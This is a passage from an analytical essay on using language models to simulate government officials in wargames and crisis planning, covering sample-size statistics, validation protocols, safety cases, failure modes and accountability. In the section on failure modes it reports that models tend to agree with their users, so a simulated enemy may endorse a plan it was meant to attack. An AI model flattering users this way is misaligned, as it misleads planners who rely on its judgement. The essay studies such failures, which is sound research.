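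In Sweden, calibration helped as much as adding 15 per cent more participants would have, or about 250 people on top of the 1,657 in the human sample. But the useful information was in four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and a simple regression on the answers came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain in every arm. In Ghana, where people's choices depended heavily on their village, no gain was distinguishable from zero.

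Ten officials who deliberate in two committees of five supply two group decisions, not ten. Batistoni and colleagues faced a similar problem with Ghanaian participants grouped in villages. When they spread the same number of participants over many more villages, the standard error fell by 31 to 41 per cent. To gain as much by adding more whole villages, they would have needed about 2.7 times as many participants. Anyone with access to a few officials should probably decide how to group them before choosing a model to add.

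### Ten officials in each arm

Suppose ten officials read a briefing with a deadline, ten read one without, and about half of each group would strike. The standard error of the effect is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.22

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 44 points either side of the estimate. If the officials' strike rate rises by 20 points, the interval runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 64, and nearly any model's result would fall within that range. A researcher would need about 90 officials in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

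How much a model can reduce this error depends on the correlation. The next table assumes that there are many more officials to simulate, that the model's answers vary as much as people's, and that the weight is optimal.

| Correlation within each version | Standard error, best weight | Standard error, full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.224 | 0.316 |
| 0.12 | 0.222 | 0.297 |
| 0.26 | 0.216 | 0.272 |
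| 0.50 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| 0.80 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

The full correction makes things worse unless the correlation is above 0.5. Even the best weight hardly helps at the correlations researchers have found so far.

In practice nobody knows the best weight, and estimating it from so few people adds error. Mani and colleagues worked out when this error exceeds the benefit. For an average estimated from *n* human answers with a bell-shaped distribution, the weighted correction improves on human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With ten answers, the threshold is about 0.35, above every correlation that Wang and colleagues found in their 12 experiments. With 100 answers, the threshold falls to 0.10. With ten answers, a model with no useful information adds 11 per cent to the variance.

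The usual software would not reveal this. The standard calculation uses the same answers to choose the weight and to make the estimate. Mani and colleagues prove that it always gives a smaller variance than a calculation from human data alone, even when the true error has grown. In their test with 20 human-checked cases and a very good predictor (a correlation of 0.81), its intervals contained the true value 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the checked cases alone.

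People's inconsistency also limits how much a model can help. Suppose two answers from the same official, given weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.5. Even a perfect model that gave each official's exact probability of striking could not predict which way the official would go that day. Its correlation with the answers would be at most 0.71 (√0.5), and it would reduce the standard error from 0.22 to 0.16.

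Calibration also cannot help with some small groups, because it gains precision from model answers for members who have not answered themselves. If all 12 voting members of an interest-rate committee take part, no members are left to simulate. Researchers could treat meetings as the cases instead, since there are many more meetings than members, but a war cabinet may meet on a comparable crisis only once.

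A model is most likely to help when officials differ a lot from one another, when their records show how they differ, and when many more officials have records than have time to answer questions. A legislature might meet these conditions, but the Swedish result suggests trying a simple regression on past votes first.

Asking each official about both versions would often help more than any model. If an official's two answers have a correlation of 0.5, twenty officials who each see both versions give a standard error of about 0.11, half the original figure. A model's answers would need a correlation of 0.87 with the officials' answers to do as well. However, officials may notice what has changed and answer accordingly, so it is better to hide the change inside two different stories.

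A model that gets only the direction of an effect right can also reduce the number of officials needed. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) proposes tests that are more sensitive to an effect in the direction the model predicts. A standard test divides its 5 per cent risk of a false alarm equally between a rise and a fall. If the model predicts a rise, the researcher might instead assign 4.5 per cent to a rise and 0.5 per cent to a fall. Detecting a rise would then take about 74 officials per arm instead of 90, but detecting a fall would take about 134. When the model is right, this saves more than calibration usually has, and it relies on predicting direction, which models do best. The researcher has to register the prediction before seeing any human answers.

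Zhu and colleagues' data also offer some support for using a model without correction. GPT-4o alone had a typical error of 0.224, compared with 0.185 for lopsided samples of about 38 people. If error grows in the usual way as samples shrink, samples of twenty people would have done slightly worse than the model. With very few officials, a moderately biased model may therefore be the better guide. But a researcher would have to judge the model's bias from tests on other people or other tasks, and Hullman and colleagues warn against assuming that such results carry over. Zhu and colleagues' data came from members of the public, on tasks for which the prompt had been selected.

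### Who can take the officials' place in a test?

When researchers can't reach serving officials, they can use evidence from other people, but every substitute adds a gap between the people tested and the officials the model is meant to represent. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why such gaps are hard to measure in foreign policy. Governments keep some of their preferences private and deliberately misrepresent others, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 publication records on AI and related fields and found only 12 relevant papers.

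Retired officials come closest to serving ones in experience, and several of the wargames with human players have used them. But they no longer read secret briefings, answer to a superior or risk a career, and they may choose what they now wish they had chosen in office. Those who volunteer for games may also differ from those who don't. Asking a few serving officials the same questions would be only a weak check. With 100 retired officials and ten serving ones, a difference of less than about 32 percentage points in their strike rates could easily go unnoticed.

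Mid-career officers are easier to find in large numbers, because staff colleges teach them in groups and already use games. They are almost the target population for a model that plays a military planning staff, but they differ from ministers in responsibility and background. A major recommends an option to someone else, while a minister has to defend the choice before a parliament and may have no military training.

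Declassified deliberations record what leaders said when the danger was real, which no game can do. But they are old, and officials decided which pages to release. Historians have quoted the famous ones so often that they are almost certainly in a model's training data. Transcripts also can't show a treatment effect, because the leaders faced only one version of their crisis. The best material is whatever an archive releases after a model's training has ended. For example, before the Federal Reserve releases its next transcripts, researchers could have a model predict what each member argued, then compare its predictions with the record. Many of those arguments would still be unpublished when the model made its predictions, although the decisions would already be public.

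A forecast registered before an event compares the model with the right people under real stakes. The researcher has the model give a probability for each possible decision, stores it with a date, and scores it after the official has acted. Success on the routine decisions officials make every month may not carry over to desperate ones, which they make perhaps once in a career. This kind of validation is also slow. Only cases where the model and a simple rule disagree can show that the model is better, and the model would have to win six of those in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation. If a model of the Federal Reserve disagreed with the rule "same as last time" at one meeting in five, six disagreements would take nearly four years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

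Of these sources, only repeated human games, in which several teams play the same role with the same briefing and the same earlier moves, can show how often people agree with one another, which sets a ceiling for the agreement to expect from a model. Twenty separate pairs of teams would give their rate of agreement on one decision only to within about 22 percentage points, so the ceiling is uncertain unless the teams make many decisions. The ceiling for real officials may also differ from the one for players. Officials may agree more than strangers in a game do because they share doctrine, advisers and intelligence, or less if their ministries are rivals.

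Each substitute leaves different gaps, so it helps to use more than one. If a model matches retired officials in a game and also forecasts serving officials' routine decisions well, its success is harder to attribute to the peculiarities of either test. If it does well on one test and badly on the other, the researcher learns where not to use it.

### A protocol

A researcher could put these pieces together as follows. The running example is a model that plays deputy ministers in a naval crisis.

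1. Define the target. "Serving deputy ministers of NATO members who must respond to a naval incident within a day" is a target, and "decision-makers in crises" is not. Pozniak and Sania recommend splitting foreign-policy work into bounded tasks that evaluators can score, and leaving people to put the results back together. If the human answers will come from substitutes, write down who they are and which gap remains.

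2. Choose one quantity, such as the change in the strike rate when the briefing sets a deadline. A model that passes on this quantity has not passed on the strike rate itself, or on the differences between ministers. Ask the model for probabilities instead of single choices. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced their tuned models' probabilities with yes-or-no answers drawn from them, the average gain in Sweden fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

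3. Pick the baselines that the model has to beat. One should be a forecast of no effect, which in Batistoni and colleagues' trials was about as accurate as most of the models tuned on the pilot. Others are a simple regression, an expert's guess, and the answers of ordinary people. The last is a serious rival, because officials and the public usually react to a change in much the same way and a survey of the public is cheap. Use the baselines and the expected correlation to decide how many human answers to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this.

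4. Write an unseen test. List all the versions of the scenario, draw the ones that people will answer at random, and keep them offline until the test is over. Use different people for developing the prompt and for testing it, and keep each committee entirely on one side of that line. The models trained on the Ghanaian pilot had learned which villages vaccinated, so they looked accurate wherever a familiar village name came up.

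5. Freeze the model. Record the exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of runs and the rule for unusable answers. Then collect and date all of the model's answers before any official sees the scenario. *AI Behavioral Science* calls for reporting standards because an AI system, unlike most subjects of research, can change between tests. If the developer replaces the version, the new one has to take the test again.

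6. Set the failure threshold before looking at the human answers. The model might fail, for example, if its effect is more than 10 points from the officials' effect, or if it does no better than the best baseline. Then work out whether the planned number of officials can deliver a verdict. Twenty officials who each answer both versions give an interval of about 22 points either side. They can expose a model that is 40 points off, but they cannot show that another is within 10. If the interval contains values on both sides of the threshold, record the result as undecided and treat the model as untested for that use.

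## How much evidence does each use of a stand-in require?

Validating a model against officials takes months and requires time from people who have little to spare, so it makes sense only where a wrong answer would do serious harm. An error could disrupt an exercise that a naval staff tried out on a model, but it could lead to war if a cabinet used the same model to judge whether a rival would fire on its ships. The table orders six uses roughly by how much harm an error would do.

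| Use | What a wrong answer can cost | What the model has to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing a scenario before people play it | Wasted staff time | Plausible text |
| Training staff | Habits that fail against a real opponent | Plausible text and the opponent's typical choices |
| Finding overlooked moves | False confidence that the list is complete | Nothing about people, if experts judge each move |
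| Screening experiments | A wasted experiment, or a real effect that nobody tests | The direction and ranking of treatment effects |
| Forecasting an adversary | A misjudged threat or offer | The choice of a particular leader or government |
| Informing doctrine or crisis policy | Lives, and the same mistake in every crisis the doctrine covers | The distribution of choices and the size of effects, in crises that have not happened yet |

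### What tests have shown for each use

There is direct evidence for using language models in rehearsal. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), wargaming experts compared texts by a language model with texts by people, for tasks from several stages of preparing and running a game. On every task that allowed a comparison, they rated the model's texts as good as the human ones or better. The researchers deliberately tested game materials instead of simulated decisions, so the result does not apply to models as players. It also shows only that experts liked the texts, not that games built from them work.

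Military training already uses AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a contest in which US Marines and other service members face an AI-controlled enemy with drone swarms and carrier groups. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up the referee's work (War Room, 2026). Earlier games there had so many rules that they interfered with learning.

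A training opponent has to be believable, and the NATO attachés found ChatGPT's Russia coherent but too reasonable. Officers who practise only against that Russia may be unprepared for a reckless one, unless an instructor tells them what was missing. No published study appears to compare officers trained against models with officers trained against people. Errors matter more if the game also grades the players. Wargaming Weekly (2026), in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)*, lists a story about AI in such games, where an erratic opponent or judge could damage an officer's career.

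A model that suggests overlooked moves does not need to resemble real officials, because experts can judge each suggestion on its merits. The human council at George Mason University said it would have adopted some of GPT-4's ideas. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) automates the search for enemy responses in 50 scenarios, including maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation. It scores the responses with a checklist of military doctrine and a simplified combat calculation. Neither score measures whether experienced planners would have missed those responses. In a better test, planners would write their own list first, and researchers would then count the worthwhile responses the model added.

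Treating the model's list as complete would be a serious mistake. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, points out that language models favour likely text, which makes them less likely to produce unusual scenarios.

The evidence is fairly good for using a model to choose which experiments to run. GPT-4's predictions ranked the effects of survey experiments well, and officials usually react to a change in a scenario much as the public does. Suppose a researcher has 40 possible changes to a briefing and enough officers to test ten. The researcher can use the model's rankings to choose eight, but should pick the other two at random from those ranked low, to check for effects the model misses.

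No published test has measured how well a stand-in predicts a head of state's decisions in a crisis. The best record so far is for the Federal Reserve's routine decisions. An analyst forecasting an adversary can still treat a virtual president's answer as one more untested opinion, but should not count it as confirmation of the analyst's own view, since both may be based on the same public writings.

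Using stand-ins to inform doctrine and crisis policy requires more evidence than any other use, but it has the least evidence behind it. Language models have often exaggerated the size of effects and understated how much people vary. No test has shown that they estimate both accurately for officials, let alone for officials in a kind of war that has not occurred.

### The case for requiring a safety case

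Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An outsider can trace each claim in an auditable safety case to its evidence.

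Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for. In a naval crisis game, that would probably include the model, the prompts, the referee and the analyst who summarises the results. The engineers state the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as peacetime incidents between two navies. They then work out what could go wrong and how likely and harmful it would be, add safeguards, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work continues from the first design until the system is retired, so a new model version would reopen the safety case.

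Matlin and Riedl discuss open-ended games, in which players describe their moves in their own words and a referee decides what happens. If language models fill both roles, they determine what each side attempts and what happens as a result. Ordinary benchmarks do not test models in these roles. Playing more games may expose failures, but it cannot prove that there are none. After 300 games without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and that limit applies only to crises like the ones played.

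They name five ways in which such games fail. One is decision laundering, in which a simulation appears to give independent support to a choice somebody has already made. Suppose a simulated cabinet orders a strike in 20 per cent of runs. Staff who want a strike and run the game ten times have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one run that orders it, and they can show the minister only that run.

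Adjudication opacity means that nobody can see why the referee ruled as it did. In RAND's mathematical game of the 1950s, a player who disliked the effect of a hydrogen bomb could look it up in a table and dispute the number. A referee model may write that a fleet has lost two frigates without basing the loss on any number that a player could look up.

Role collapse occurs when simulated players stop behaving like the people they are supposed to represent. In the Taiwan Strait game of Lamparth and colleagues, simulated teams of pacifists made much the same choices as simulated teams of sociopaths. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 100 studies in *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, suggest that one cause is training. Models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest may struggle to play an enemy who is none of these. Models also tend to agree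 with their users, so a simulated enemy may endorse a plan it was supposed to attack.

A referee model can also make a crisis worse than the players intended, which Matlin and Riedl call escalation through adjudication. Suppose one side fires a warning shot and the referee writes that it killed two sailors. The other side retaliates, and the analysts conclude that the players were aggressive. Payne's nuclear game also had accidents, but its rules stated how likely they were, so a reader can separate the accidents from the players' choices.

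The last item on their list is a failure of strategic imagination. At George Mason, for example, only the human players thought of escorting merchant ships. If a model never proposes a move, such as cutting an undersea cable, running it a thousand more times won't reveal that option.

This is a convincing case against using simulated officials for forecasts and crisis policy, where mistakes would do the most harm and no test supports the use. As a general rule, it is too broad, because it would apply even to an officer who reads a simulated game and thinks of a new question. Human wargames also inform policy without safety cases. Long also doubts that engineers know how to apply their methods to highly capable AI, so the rule could amount to a ban. Matlin and Riedl would presumably accept a ban for now, since they think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents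 that influence decisions.

### The case for cheap, repeated play

Advocates of simulated play begin with the weaknesses of human games. CSIS expects wider access to AI tools to bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. Cohen, who is sceptical of AI players, reports that moderate advocates, including one at RAND, emphasise being able to repeat games that take a lot of time and staff.

Repeating a game helps reveal rare outcomes. If an accident leads to war in 5 per cent of games, the chance of seeing this at least once is more than 99 per cent in 100 games, compared with 5 per cent in one. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, describes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy moves before any people play. The organisers can then focus their one human game on the turn where the simulated games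 diverged most.

League and Dawson add that human games are themselves poorly validated. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control games. Players differ in background and in how they feel on the day, and even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to account for these differences.

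When only a few human games are available, even a biased model can give a better estimate than those games. Suppose 20 in 100 expert teams would open fire in a crisis, and a model does so in 40 of 100 runs. The model is off by 20 points, but a rate estimated from two human games has a typical error of 28 points.

Without many more human games, though, nobody would know how far off the model is. Repeating a simulation can also make an arbitrary result look reliable. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with the other or exploit them. Two GPT-5.2 players cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the prompt gave their persona in a plain format, and 23 per cent when it gave a matched persona in a descriptive format. Against opponents with fixed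 strategies, the same change shifted cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points. The effect was also larger in play between two models for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but smaller for DeepSeek V3.2.

An analyst who had run GPT-5.2 a thousand times in only one format would have had a very precise number and no sign that the other format gives a different one. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card to prevent this. The researcher writes down the claim, lists changes that ought to affect it (such as who can talk to whom) and changes that ought not to (such as the persona's format), and tests both kinds. If the format matters, the researcher labels the claim "implementation-sensitive" on the card. A claim that passes these tests is robust, but the tests don't show whether people would behave that way.

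Panda and Reddie raise a more fundamental objection. They regard wargaming as a way to study how people think, and see games played entirely by models as a category error that turns wargaming into a search for the best strategy. Chen's paper suggests a reply. It draws on Steve Bankes, who helped build RAND's artificial leaders and later distinguished models that substitute for a real system from models used to explore what follows from many different assumptions. An exploratory model might show that a blockade plan fails whenever the rival has less than two days to answer. That finding doesn't depend on how often such deadlines occur, and planners can take it to people who know the rival. Chen worries, though, that policymakers will be tempted to ask a simulation for answers if it replies in sentences, and concedes that exploration can also produce false confidence.

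Agreement with people does not matter when a model plays the advisory software a ministry actually uses, because the model is not standing in for a person. League and Dawson want AI systems in wargames because they expect the same systems to inform real national security decisions.

Planners have a strong argument for using repeated play to identify possible outcomes, but only a weak one for using it to estimate how often those outcomes would occur.

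### Who answers for what simulated officials chose?

A minister can question an adviser before following a recommendation, and a parliament can question them both afterwards. Simulated deputies cannot testify and have no jobs to lose. If staff write in a memo that "nine of ten simulated deputies chose a blockade", they are reporting ten answers that one model gave to a prompt one of them wrote, although it sounds like the result of a consultation. The responsibility belongs to the people who chose the model, wrote the prompt and selected the runs, and to the minister who acted on them, though each of them may be tempted to blame the simulation.

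Research on AI in decisions to use force describes related risks. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report from the Australian National University, warns that people who accept computer output without question may stop using and maintaining their own judgement. It also asks how opaque systems affect the legitimacy of a decision to go to war, at home and abroad. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, on military software that recommends actions, argues that such systems shape the available choices before a person sees them. Similarly, a minister who picks one of three options from a simulated cabinet may never learn of a fourth that the cabinet discarded.

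CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions throughout the life of a military AI system, so that independent reviewers can trace who was responsible. Similar records would help with a simulated cabinet. They should include every run, even those left out of the memo, and the name of the official who accepted the result as evidence.

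Simulating a foreign leader raises few new problems of consent, because foreign leaders never agreed to the profiles that intelligence analysts already write about them. A government's own officials have stronger grounds to object. An official who joins a wargame for an afternoon has not agreed to a digital twin that the ministry can question for years about subjects she never discussed. The ministry should ask separately for that permission, limit what the twin is used for, and let her see and dispute its answers.

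Some researchers go further and argue that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. An inaccurate simulation of a minority may replace the group's real views in a policy debate. Better accuracy does not remove the concern, because a government could use an accurate simulation to manipulate the group.

### Rules and evaluation programmes

No government appears to have published a rule, evaluation programme or procurement standard specifically for language models that play officials, though some broader rules come close. US Defense Department Instruction 5000.61 requires the department to accredit a model or simulation for a specific intended use. That is the right principle for stand-ins, but no public example of an accredited simulated cabinet seems to exist. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk, but exempts systems used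 exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Armed forces also have handbooks for wargames in general. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies traditional refereeing practices to AI judges, cites a German military handbook from 2024. Professional interest is growing quickly. The US Naval War College held its first conference on AI in wargaming in 2026.

Public research gives a procurement officer little to build on. Of the 12 relevant papers that Pozniak and Sania found in their July 2026 review, seven tested models on substitutes for diplomacy, mostly the games Diplomacy and Civilization. Only five directly studied real-world statecraft, including the Taiwan Strait study by Lamparth and colleagues and the escalation study by Rivera and colleagues. The count is probably too low, because the five don't include Jensen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of foreign policy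 decisions, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere. They also screened only titles and abstracts, and acknowledge that governments may run classified tests.

They found four weaknesses in the existing evaluations. The tests simplify diplomacy so much that it no longer resembles real diplomacy. Researchers have no common public data, since states rarely release records of real negotiations. Few tests measure trust or the handling of emotions. Projects also define success so differently that nobody can compare their results.

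Pozniak and Sania propose starting from the work a ministry needs done. For each task, evaluators would write a card specifying what the model receives, what it must produce and which person remains responsible. The card would also list which parts of the answer evaluators can score directly, which need expert judgement, and which nobody can settle. Evaluators would compare people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. A ministry considering buying a virtual adversary, for example, would give it to half of its analysts, have all of them register forecasts, and check whether the half with the model did better.
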